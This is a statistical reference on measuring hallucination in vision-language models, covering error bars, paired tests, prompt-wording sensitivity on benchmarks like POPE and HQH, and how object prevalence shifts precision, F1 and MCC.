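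*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that takes the correlation directly from the results, so a tester doesn't have to guess ρ. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the formula adds a term that is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

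A test without errors can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between results for the same image, because all the results are the same. The tester has to take ρ from elsewhere, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Qiu found that three earlier systems were nearly as good as ten for predicting the effect of clustering on a typical new system's score in the programming test. Suppose a model answers 300 questions about 50 images without a hallucination. If the design effect is 1.5, those questions are equivalent to 200 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent for the hallucination rate instead of 1 percent.

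Averaging POPE's three versions also adds less evidence than it seems to. The versions give 9,000 scores per model, but they share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so there are at most 6,000 distinct questions, still about only 500 images. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, InternVL2.5-26B finds 1,402 of the 1,500 present objects in every version because the same answers are counted three times. If ρ is 0.1 for every pair of questions about an image, the average accuracy over all three versions is as precise as an estimate from about 2,500 independent questions, compared with 2,000 for a single version. The margin of error falls only from 1.3 to 1.2 points.

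### Is the top of the POPE table a ranking?

In Neuhaus and Hein's table of average scores for 17 models, the F1 scores of the top ten range from 88.8 to 90.1 percent. This 1.3-point spread is about as large as the margin of error on either side of one model's accuracy.

F1 needs its own interval, however, because it is a ratio of counts and not an average of question scores. On the popular version, Ovis2-2B, sixth in the table, finds 1,330 of the 1,500 present objects and hallucinates 153 times, for an F1 of 89.2 percent. A rough linear approximation gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points before allowing for clustering.

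A better method is to bootstrap over images. The tester draws 500 images at random from the 500 in the benchmark, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates F1, including all of an image's questions each time it was drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the F1 values form the interval. Resampling individual questions would ignore the clustering and usually make the interval too narrow.

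The bootstrap needs enough clusters to resample, and POPE's 500 images should be plenty. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole sources contained the target 85 percent of the time with ten maths templates and 53 percent with two code repositories. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow in small samples, even with independent questions. For small samples, they recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by simulating plausible values for the four cells of the confusion matrix and computing F1 from each set.

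### Two models on the same questions

Overlapping intervals do not settle which of two models is better. If both answered the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, and much of the noise cancels out in the difference. A paired test takes advantage of this. Suppose two models answer the same 3,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
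| **Model A right** | 2,595 | 120 |
| **Model A wrong** | 90 | 195 |

Model A scores 90.5 percent and model B 89.5 percent. On 2,790 questions the models are both right or both wrong, which gives no information about which is better. The evidence lies in the other 210. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of these. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (120 − 90) ÷ √(120 + 90) = 2.1

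By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, so this one barely qualifies. If a tester treated the results as two independent samples, the standard error would be 0.77 points and the 1-point difference would have a z of only 1.3, which is not significant.

Researchers in remote sensing often checked two maps at the same places and then compared them with a test for independent samples. Foody pointed out this mistake in 2004 and recommended McNemar's test for such cases.

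A paired comparison still has to allow for clustering. If the differences between the models also had a design effect of 1.5, z would fall from 2.1 to 1.7. A correlation of 0.023 within images would be enough to bring z below 1.96. The correlation may well be smaller for differences than for scores, since a dark photograph lowers both models' scores, but the tester has to check. Miller gives a clustered formula for paired differences. For a claim about hallucinations, the tester should also compare the models on the "no" questions alone, because overall accuracy counts omissions too.

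Miller recommends calculating how many questions a test needs before running it. In the example, the models disagree on 7 percent of the questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the tester would need about 5,500 independent questions, or about 8,200 with a design effect of 1.5. One version of POPE has 3,000 questions, too few to detect a difference that small reliably.

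### Several answers to the same question

A model can also give different answers to the same question because its word choice is usually partly random. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to run each question several times. It warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

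Repetition reduces only part of the noise. With n independent questions and K answers to each, Miller's formula is:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

If a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of its average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repetition helps much less when the model nearly always gives the same answer to a question. The tester should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error, so that five captions for each of 500 images count as 500 observations rather than 2,500.

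Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67 percent at the normal temperature but 75 percent at zero, where it always gives its more likely answer. For yes/no probes that the model answers without reasoning first, a better option is to use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score, which removes the variation within a question.

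How much repetition helps depends on what the tester wants to conclude. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough repetitions, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions. Someone choosing a model for new images needs the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider.

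### Comparing many models at once

A table of 17 models contains 136 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would still find about seven significant differences on average. The top ten models form 45 pairs, of which about two would be false alarms. A reader who looks through the table for a striking difference is likely to find one of these false alarms.

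The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Šidák's correction for 45 comparisons lowers the 5 percent threshold to about 0.11 percent, which requires a z of about 3.3. The z of 2.1 in the paired example would no longer be significant. If the tester had planned to compare only those two models, no correction would be needed.

Šidák's threshold can be stricter than necessary for significance tests, because models that answer the same questions have correlated scores. The Romano–Wolf method accounts for those correlations by resampling the questions to find how large the biggest difference between models gets by chance. Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 cases. For smaller tests, or when a model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which adjusts the ordinary test results. The five-case limit matters for hallucination tests, where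 a good model may make only three or four errors. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, also groups models into bands when the data cannot separate them. A leaderboard could do the same instead of giving separate ranks to models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

### Which formulas hold up in small samples

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for error bars on language model tests, and its advice on clustering and pairing still holds. The main dispute since then is about small tests. Miller uses the normal approximation and recommends tests of about 1,000 questions or more. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which are common where expert labels are expensive. The International Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty but does not specify a formula.

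Arawjo tested the alternatives on simulated samples of up to 100 cases, including samples with very high or very low rates. The table gives the results for right-or-wrong scores. Coverage is the share of nominal 95 percent intervals that contained the true value.

| Task | Recommended method | Result | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One rate** | Wilson interval | 95% coverage, 91% in the worst setting | Normal approximation: 83%, 17% in the worst |
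| **Difference between two models on the same questions** | Bonett–Price interval | 98% coverage, 92% in the worst setting | Ordinary bootstrap: 78%, 1% in the worst |
| **Significance of that difference** | McNemar's test, mid-p version | 2% false alarms, 8% in the worst setting | Ordinary bootstrap: 3%, 11% in the worst |

The Bonett–Price interval adds one case to each of the two disagreement counts before applying the normal formula, so it does not collapse when one count is zero. Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian method's coverage was almost as good as Bonett–Price's, at 97 percent on average and 89 percent in the worst setting, but it took far longer to run.

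All the recommended methods in the table treat the cases as independent. For a new benchmark, the easiest way to meet that condition is to sample more images and ask one question about each. When ρ is 0.1, 300 questions about 300 randomly sampled images carry as much information as 450 questions about 75 images.

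## Does the wording of the question change the measured rate?

A margin of error accounts for the choice of questions and the randomness in a model's answers, but not for how the tester words the questions. "Is there a dog in the image?" and "Is it true that the image contains no dog?" are about the same fact. If a model's answers depend on the wording, the two wordings give different hallucination rates for the same images and answer key, and adding more questions with either wording will not remove the difference.

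Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, looked for such effects with methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Their framework, HQM (Hallucination benchmark Quality Measurement), has four indicators:

- **Test-retest reliability:** the correlation between the models' scores in two runs of the same benchmark with different random seeds.
- **Parallel-forms reliability:** the correlation between the models' scores on the original benchmark and on a reworded version. Yes/no questions become negated questions with the opposite correct answer, while caption prompts and open questions get synonymous wording.
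- **Content validity:** the share of sampled test items that have a clear question and a correct reference answer, and that test the intended kind of hallucination.
- **Criterion validity:** the correlation between the automatic scores and human judgments of the models' answers.

Yan and colleagues applied HQM to six benchmarks, using 20 checkpoints (released versions) of nine open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. Two of the benchmarks are halves of AMBER. AMBER-d uses yes/no questions, and AMBER-g uses captions scored with CHAIR. OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR beyond a fixed list of objects. In MMHal and GAVIE, models give free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded in this study.

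| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Content | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **POPE** | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| **AMBER-d** | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **AMBER-g** | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| **OpenCHAIR** | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| **MMHal** | Free answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| **GAVIE** | Free answers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

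A second run of POPE reproduces the first almost perfectly, but a model's POPE score poorly predicts its score on the reversed questions. POPE's scores also agree closely with human judgments, so the difference comes from changes in the model's answers, not from the scoring.

### Models that favour one answer

Some models answer yes, or no, to almost everything. Yan and colleagues give figures for four of them on POPE:

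| Model | Accuracy, original | "Yes" answers, original | Accuracy, reversed | "Yes" answers, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MiniGPT4-Llama2** | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
| **Otter** | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| **MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B** | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |
| **Qwen-VL-7B** | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |

The two MiniGPT4 models have the same accuracy on the original questions but very different hallucination rates. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so if every answer that isn't a yes is a no:

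false positive rate = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 0.5

The hallucination rate is about 84 percent for MiniGPT4-Llama2 and 15 percent for MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna model hallucinates less mainly because it rarely answers yes, and it finds only a quarter of the objects that are present.

Reversing the questions raises Qwen-VL-7B's measured false positive rate from about 3 percent to 98 percent, if its answers are taken literally. On the reversed questions, "no" means that the object is present, and the model answers "no" 98 percent of the time.

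Li and colleagues presented POPE as stable under rewording. They tried four versions of the question on LLaVA, such as "Can you see a dog in the image?", and its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent. But LLaVA answered yes to more than 95 percent of the standard questions, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 percent on a balanced test. The score would therefore change little as long as LLaVA kept answering yes to nearly every question. None of the four versions reversed the correct answer.

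The favoured answer can also depend on the task. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" more than 90 percent of the time on three benchmarks where "yes" is correct for close to half the questions. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports a "yes" rate of only 41 to 45 percent for the same model on POPE. Text-only models can favour "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) turned two-option questions about English legal texts into yes/no questions, and five language models chose "no" 31 to 203 percent more often than they had chosen the equivalent option. A tester therefore cannot subtract a standard "yes" bias from every score.

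### Two caption prompts, two lengths

Captions have no "yes" to favour, but the prompt affects how much a model writes. Yan and colleagues compared two prompts that most people would treat as identical. These are results from AMBER-g, where CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are invented:

| Model | "Describe the image." | "Provide a description of the image." |
|---|---|---|
| **InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL** | 105 words, CHAIR 15.1% | 10 words, CHAIR 3.7% |
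| **InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B** | 81 words, CHAIR 8.5% | 11 words, CHAIR 3.1% |
| **InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B** | 56 words, CHAIR 10.9% | 23 words, CHAIR 4.4% |
| **Otter** | 47 words, CHAIR 10.2% | 63 words, CHAIR 12.8% |

Otter has the second-lowest hallucination rate of the four models with one prompt and the highest with the other. Later object mentions must be more likely to be hallucinated, because otherwise response length would not affect this form of CHAIR. This is probably because a model names the obvious objects first.

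Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. When they replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 to 99 words and its CHAIRi rose from 14.8 to 30.2 percent. InstructBLIP's captions were about eight words long with either prompt, and its CHAIRi stayed at about 2.5 percent.

Researchers still run CHAIR under different conditions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) caps captions at 140 tokens, while *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) allows 512, so their scores are not comparable even for the same model.

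Caption length also makes it harder to tell whether a method reduces hallucination. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut average caption length from 61 to 30 words, so part of its lower CHAIR score could come from the shorter captions. With both versions capped at 64 tokens, the share of captions with an invented object still fell from 28.0 to 21.5 percent. This is better evidence, but the captions produced with the method were still much shorter, at 28 words against 50.

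Another remedy, in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), is to divide CHAIRs by the average caption length. This can overcorrect, because CHAIRs cannot exceed 100 percent however long the captions are. In the earlier example of a constant 5 percent risk per mention, the adjusted score is 4.8 points per mention for captions with three mentions but only 3.2 for captions with twenty, so the longer captions look safer although the risk is the same. Comparing captions of similar length avoids the problem.

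### HQH, the alternative benchmark

Yan and colleagues responded by building HQH (High-Quality Hallucination benchmark), which uses open questions to avoid the bias towards answering "yes" and the variation in caption length. It has 4,000 image-question pairs, 500 for each of eight topics: existence, count, colour, action, spatial relation, comparison, environment and text. A language model drafted the questions from the annotations of Visual Genome, an existing image collection, and people removed the faulty ones.

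GPT-4o first checks whether each main answer matches the reference answer, then counts additional claims that contradict the image. The overall hallucination rate is the share of answers with a wrong main answer or at least one false additional claim. HQH does well on HQM's measures, with a test-retest reliability of 0.998, a parallel-forms reliability of 0.986 and a criterion validity of 0.96.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate (37.0 percent) and BLIP2-OPT-3B the highest (86.3 percent). Counting the additional claims changes some comparisons. GLM-4V-9B gave fewer wrong main answers than Qwen-VL-7B (32.1 against 40.1 percent), but its overall rate was higher (42.2 against 40.3 percent) because it made more false additional claims.

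HQH's rates still depend on the prompt. When Yan and colleagues added a marker that tells MiniGPT-V2 to treat the input as a question about an image, the model's overall rate fell from 76.0 to 62.2 percent, mostly because it stopped adding remarks. Parallel-forms reliability is a correlation, so it can stay high despite such shifts. If a new wording doubled every model's rate, the correlation would be 1. The correlation of 0.986 therefore supports HQH's rankings more than any particular rate.

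### How much of the effect is negation?

The gap between 0.36 for POPE and 0.986 for HQH also overstates the difference between the formats, because rewording POPE's questions changed their correct answers, while HQH's questions only had words replaced with synonyms. *PARC* (2025), a broader study of prompt changes, found that vision-language models perform better under simple rephrasing than under changes that alter the expected answer.

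Reversing a question also tests whether a model understands "not". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions such as "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", with two answers to choose from. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points across 20 models, and the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2 to 72.7 percent. A habit of answering yes cannot explain the drop, because "yes" was not an option. Negated yes/no questions can also be ambiguous. Braun points out that a "yes" to "Don't you agree?" may not mean agreement.

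The figures from Yan and colleagues suggest that both causes contribute. A model that overlooked the negation would give the same answers as before, so its accuracy would become 100 percent minus the original. MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B comes close to this on AMBER-d, where its accuracy falls from 62.2 to 39.8 percent. By that rule, Qwen-VL-7B would have fallen to 20.9 percent on POPE, but it switched to answering no almost every time and scored 50.0 percent.

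The small number of models is another weakness. With 20 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval for POPE's correlation of 0.36 runs from about −0.10 to 0.69. The interval for HQH's 0.986 runs from 0.96 to 0.99, so the gap between the two is real, but the sample is too small to establish that POPE is less reliable than AMBER-g, whose correlation is 0.53. Several checkpoints belong to the same model family, so the true uncertainty is larger. All nine models date from 2023.

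### Are newer models less sensitive?

Later tests still find sensitivity to wording, though most measure general accuracy or medical answers. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions with 61 different instructions. Accuracy shifted by up to 15 percent, and the two proprietary models were more sensitive than the open ones. Some instructions were deliberately odd, such as one telling the model to act as a careless student, so 15 percent is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording.

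*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used wording closer to ordinary use, with 92,856 paraphrases of yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Depending on the model, 3 to 37 percent of the paraphrases changed the answer. GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 23 percent, but they were tested only on the 500 questions that the tested models most often had trouble with, so their usual rates are probably lower. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6 to 8 percent of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to a form like "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25 to 35 percent, though a careful radiologist might also consider these slightly different questions.

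A user who rephrases a question can get a different answer even when the benchmark rate is stable. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that read pathology slides, but 8 to 23 percent of their answers changed.

Larger models do seem less affected by a related problem, false statements in the prompt. When Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added false statements about the image to prompts in *VTK-Bench*, larger Qwen3-VL models adopted them much less often. This result does not show that larger models are also less affected by rewording. None of these studies repeats the reversed POPE test on a leading model of late 2026, so the 0.36 should not be assumed to apply to current models.

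### Fixing the protocol, then varying it

Remote sensing deals with this kind of problem in the response design, which Tyukavina and colleagues describe as a how-to manual for the interpreters who assign reference labels. It defines typical cases and gives rules for uncertain ones. If a map leaves out patches of forest below a certain size, for example, the interpreters must apply the same limit. Tyukavina and colleagues also tell map makers to plan validation before they start the map.

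The equivalent for a hallucination benchmark is a protocol, written before anyone draws the test cases, that gives the exact prompt, the length limit and the rule for reading answers. Jayakumar and Thilak show how much the reading rule matters. One shortcut ignores the written answer and compares the scores that the model assigns to two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either entry in 9,000 questions. It produced capitalised forms with a space in front, which are separate entries. On the adversarial version of POPE, the shortcut raised the count of false positives from 182 to 842 out of 1,500, although the model's answers were the same. None of the six papers they surveyed states which rule it used.

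A fixed protocol makes a result repeatable, as POPE's 0.9996 shows, but the result may not hold for other wordings. Unlike an interpreter's manual, which has no effect on the map, the wording of a prompt changes the answers being tested. Testers should therefore sample wordings as well as images. With Li and colleagues' four caption prompts, LLaVA's CHAIRi was 10.5, 18.8, 14.6 and 11.6 percent. If these were a random sample of reasonable prompts, the average of 13.9 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, however many images the tester used.

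Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend averaging over many prompts after dropping the best and worst tenth of the results. This keeps one strange prompt from distorting the score, but it also leaves out the wording on which a model does worst, so a report should also give the full range.

Paired yes/no questions reveal, without using negation, whether a model always gives the same answer. Chan and colleagues used six benchmarks in which the questions in each pair differ slightly in image or text, so that one correct answer is yes and the other is no. BEAF's builders, for example, digitally removed objects from photographs. A model that always answers yes gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the pairs right, so readers still need the share of "yes" answers to interpret a low pair score. On a balanced test, they can also calculate the false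 positive rate from that share and the accuracy.

Testers should publish the share of answers they could not read as yes or no. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3 to 9 percent of answers, including hedges such as "possibly". For captions, testers should report average length and recall alongside CHAIR.

A model can give consistent answers while making little use of the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the smaller MedGemma-4B. The larger model was also more consistent when questions were paraphrased. Running part of the test with blank images is an easy way to check whether a model's answers are stable because it detects the object or because it ignores the image.

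## How does the balance of present and absent objects change the scores?

Half of POPE's questions are about objects in the image and half about absent ones. Li and colleagues chose this ratio "for label balance", and it prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. It also sets the prevalence, the share of questions whose object is present, at 50 percent. Most scores change with prevalence, even if the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same.

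Remote sensing met this problem in maps of rare change, such as the useless map that reaches 96 percent accuracy by showing no change anywhere. The reason for the high score, as Foody explains in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, is that accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

Here π is the prevalence of change, recall is the share of changed land that the map labels correctly, and specificity is the share of unchanged land that it labels correctly. The no-change map has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π, which rises as change becomes rarer.

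A map that labels all the land unchanged can even score higher on overall accuracy than a useful one. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A rule that labels everything negative is right 99.0 percent of the time. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 495 false alarms is right only 94.9 percent of the time. Stehman and Foody object to overall accuracy because it gives no information about any single class. They don't think it gives the common class too much weight, because most of the land really is unchanged.

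Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so a model that always answers no gets 50 percent. Questions in real use may not be evenly split. People asking about a holiday picture may mostly ask about things that are in it, but a weapon is almost never present in the security footage being searched for one. Checking a photograph for all 80 COCO classes when four are present gives a prevalence of 5 percent.

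### Precision at any prevalence

Prevalence has a large effect on precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Suppose a model has recall R and false positive rate F. Out of N questions, πN are about present objects, and the model correctly answers yes to πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are about absent objects, and it hallucinates on (1 − π)FN of them. Dividing the correct "yes" answers by all "yes" answers removes N:

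precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

The ratio of correct to hallucinated "yes" answers is simpler:

correct ÷ hallucinated = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (R ÷ F)

The first factor depends only on the questions and the second only on the model. On a balanced test, the first factor is 1. At a prevalence of 5 percent it is 1/19, so each correct "yes" comes with 19 times as many hallucinations as on the balanced test.

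Two models in Neuhaus and Hein's POPE results show how much the balance of present and absent objects matters. InternVL2.5-26B ranks first on average F1 over the three versions of POPE. It finds 93.5 percent of the present objects and hallucinates on an average of 216.7 of the 1,500 "no" questions, or 14.4 percent. PaliGemma2-3B ranks fourteenth. It finds 79.7 percent of the present objects but hallucinates on 40 "no" questions, or 2.7 percent. These counts use the original answer key, which contains some errors.

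Now suppose each model answers 1,000 questions and only 50 are about present objects. InternVL2.5-26B gives about 47 correct "yes" answers and 137 hallucinated ones, so roughly three of every four "yes" answers are wrong. PaliGemma2-3B gives about 40 correct and 25 hallucinated. The table compares the models at both prevalences. Its F1 values are calculated from the average counts, so they differ slightly from the published averages.

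| Score | InternVL2.5-26B, 50% present | PaliGemma2-3B, 50% present | InternVL2.5-26B, 5% present | PaliGemma2-3B, 5% present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 93.5% | 79.7% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 14.4% | 2.7% | 14.4% | 2.7% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 89.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| **Accuracy** | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| **Precision** | 86.6% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 61.1% |
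| **F1** | 89.9% | 87.4% | 39.9% | 69.2% |
| **Matthews correlation** | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

PaliGemma2-3B overtakes InternVL2.5-26B on accuracy when present objects make up less than about 46 percent of the questions, and on F1 when they make up less than about 40 percent. At 5 percent, PaliGemma2-3B leads on F1 by 29 points, and InternVL2.5-26B's accuracy is lower than the 95 percent that a model would get by always answering no.

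### Which scores stay fixed

The first three scores in the table don't change with prevalence. Recall uses only the questions about present objects, and the false positive rate uses only those about absent ones. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity, so it gives the two groups equal weight however many questions each contains.

The other four all mix the two groups. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

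MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for random guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. Baygin and colleagues examined how prevalence affects these scores for a classifier with 80 percent recall and 90 percent specificity. As prevalence fell from 50 to 0.1 percent, precision fell from 88.9 to 0.8 percent, F1 from 84.2 to 1.6 percent and MCC from 0.70 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy stayed at 85 percent. Kappa, which remote sensing used for decades, also changes with prevalence.

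A score that stays fixed is convenient for comparing tests, but it can hide errors that users would notice. In the table, balanced accuracy puts InternVL2.5-26B slightly ahead even where three quarters of its "yes" answers are wrong. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) gives a similar example, with a precision of 25 percent and a balanced accuracy of 83 percent. Balanced accuracy is calculated correctly in both cases, but it doesn't measure how likely a "yes" is to be right, which is what a user who has just read one wants to know.

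Even recall may change with prevalence. Foody points out that it is independent of prevalence only if the classifier's ability to recognise the class stays the same, and he expects it to vary in common remote-sensing applications. A region with little deforestation may have mostly small, scattered clearings, which are harder to detect than the large ones in a heavily cleared region. Similarly, photographs from a dog show have dogs in the foreground, while street photographs that happen to include a dog may show it small and half hidden. A model could have much higher recall on the first collection than on the second. The calculations for 5 percent assume that recall stays the same.

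### One number or the whole matrix?

Researchers disagree about whether any single metric is good enough for ranking models on a leaderboard. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the argument by Chicco and others that MCC should be the standard. MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and its advocates argue that it is high only if recall, specificity, precision and the share of correct "no" answers are all high. Results from the two models partly support this argument, since InternVL2.5-26B's MCC falls to 0.44 at a prevalence of 5 percent while its balanced accuracy stays at 89.5 percent.

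Foody replies that a low MCC can come from a weak classifier or a rare class, and that errors in the reference labels can also distort it. Where imbalance is a concern, advocates of MCC suggest Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. But J is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so it doesn't reflect poor precision either.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that when developers choose the classifier with the best F-score or MCC, its recall can become small as the positive class becomes rarer. A vision-language model tuned this way could answer "no" when asked about most objects that are hard to see.

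The choice between F1 and MCC matters most when models have similar scores. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) compared software fault classifiers and found that the two metrics were less likely to rank a pair differently when the difference in F1 was large. The top ten models on POPE are within 1.3 points of each other on F1, so the two metrics are likely to rank some of them differently.

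These summary scores are weak measures of hallucination mainly because they treat the two kinds of error the same or nearly the same. The hypothetical model in this reference's first confusion matrix made 20 hallucinations and 10 omissions in 200 balanced questions. A model with 10 hallucinations and 20 omissions would have the same accuracy (85 percent), balanced accuracy and MCC (0.70). Its F1 would be lower, at 84.2 instead of 85.7 percent, although it hallucinates half as often.

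Stehman and Foody accept a combined score in one situation, when two analysts have labelled the same places and nobody treats either as the reference, because swapping the analysts would change nothing. A map and its reference labels are not interchangeable, so Stehman and Foody ask for the error matrix or the accuracies of each class alongside any combined score. Reporting the matrix takes little space, since recall, the false positive rate, the prevalence and the number of cases are enough to rebuild it, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes.

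Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, favour a single number of a different kind, the expected cost. For yes/no probes it is:

expected cost per question = π × (1 − R) × cost of an omission + (1 − π) × F × cost of a hallucination

If both errors have a weight of 1, the expected loss is 1 minus accuracy. With other weights, it can determine which of the two models is the better choice. On a balanced test, InternVL2.5-26B has the lower expected loss if an omission is at least 0.85 times as bad as a hallucination. At a prevalence of 5 percent, an omission has to be more than 16 times as bad. A guard searching footage for weapons might accept that ratio because a person can check each alarm, but a blind user who relies on the answers probably would not.

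Expected cost is the best of these scores for making a decision because it makes the prevalence and the costs explicit. Developers of a public benchmark can't know these values for every reader, so they should publish the matrix so that readers can use their own.

### Reweighting a balanced test

Given a model's recall and false positive rate, one can recalculate its other scores for a different prevalence. The calculation uses the same weighting as map validation, with present and absent objects as the two strata. For an image that shows four COCO classes, POPE asks about three of them and three of the 76 absent classes. If both draws are random, each question about a present class represents 4/3 classes, and each one about an absent class represents 76/3, or about 25. One hallucination then counts as much as 19 omissions in the weighted error rate.

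Godau and colleagues tested this kind of recalculation on 30 medical image tasks. They measured each classifier on a balanced test set, then on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without recalibration of the classifiers, F1 differed by up to 46 points between the balanced and imbalanced sets, and MCC by up to 0.32. The expected cost, recalculated with the new class shares, was a reliable estimate even when those shares were slightly wrong.

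Godau and colleagues produced the imbalance by selecting images from the same collections, so the images within each class stayed similar, which may not happen in real use. The results show that the method works when the images stay similar, but Godau and colleagues still call a check on data from the new setting "indispensable".

Testers with plenty of images can also resample the test set, as Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) did in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. They ran a contest for programs that detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set had 23,176 images without visible disease and 3,232 with it, a much higher share of disease than doctors see in routine checks. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they kept all the healthy images and drew only enough diseased ones for a ratio of 100 to 1. They then measured each program's precision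 when it was set to find 90 percent of the diseased images. Precision was low for most of the 11 teams, although several programs separated the two kinds of image well. The low precision follows from the formula, which gives about 15 percent at that ratio for a program with 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of only 5 percent.

### When reweighting fails

In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) compared POPE with POPE-C, a complete version in which they asked 11 models about all 80 classes in each of 5,000 COCO images. LLaVA-v1.5's precision fell from 81.9 percent on POPE to 58.7 percent on POPE-C, and its F1 fell from 86.1 to 69.7 percent. LLaVA-v1.3's precision fell from 58.0 to 7.7 percent.

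Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucinations. This is right for the share of "yes" answers that are wrong, but the false positive rate was lower on POPE-C than on a balanced test. LLaVA-v1.5's precision of 81.9 percent and recall of 90.8 percent on the balanced test imply a false positive rate of about 20 percent, compared with at most about 5 percent on POPE-C.

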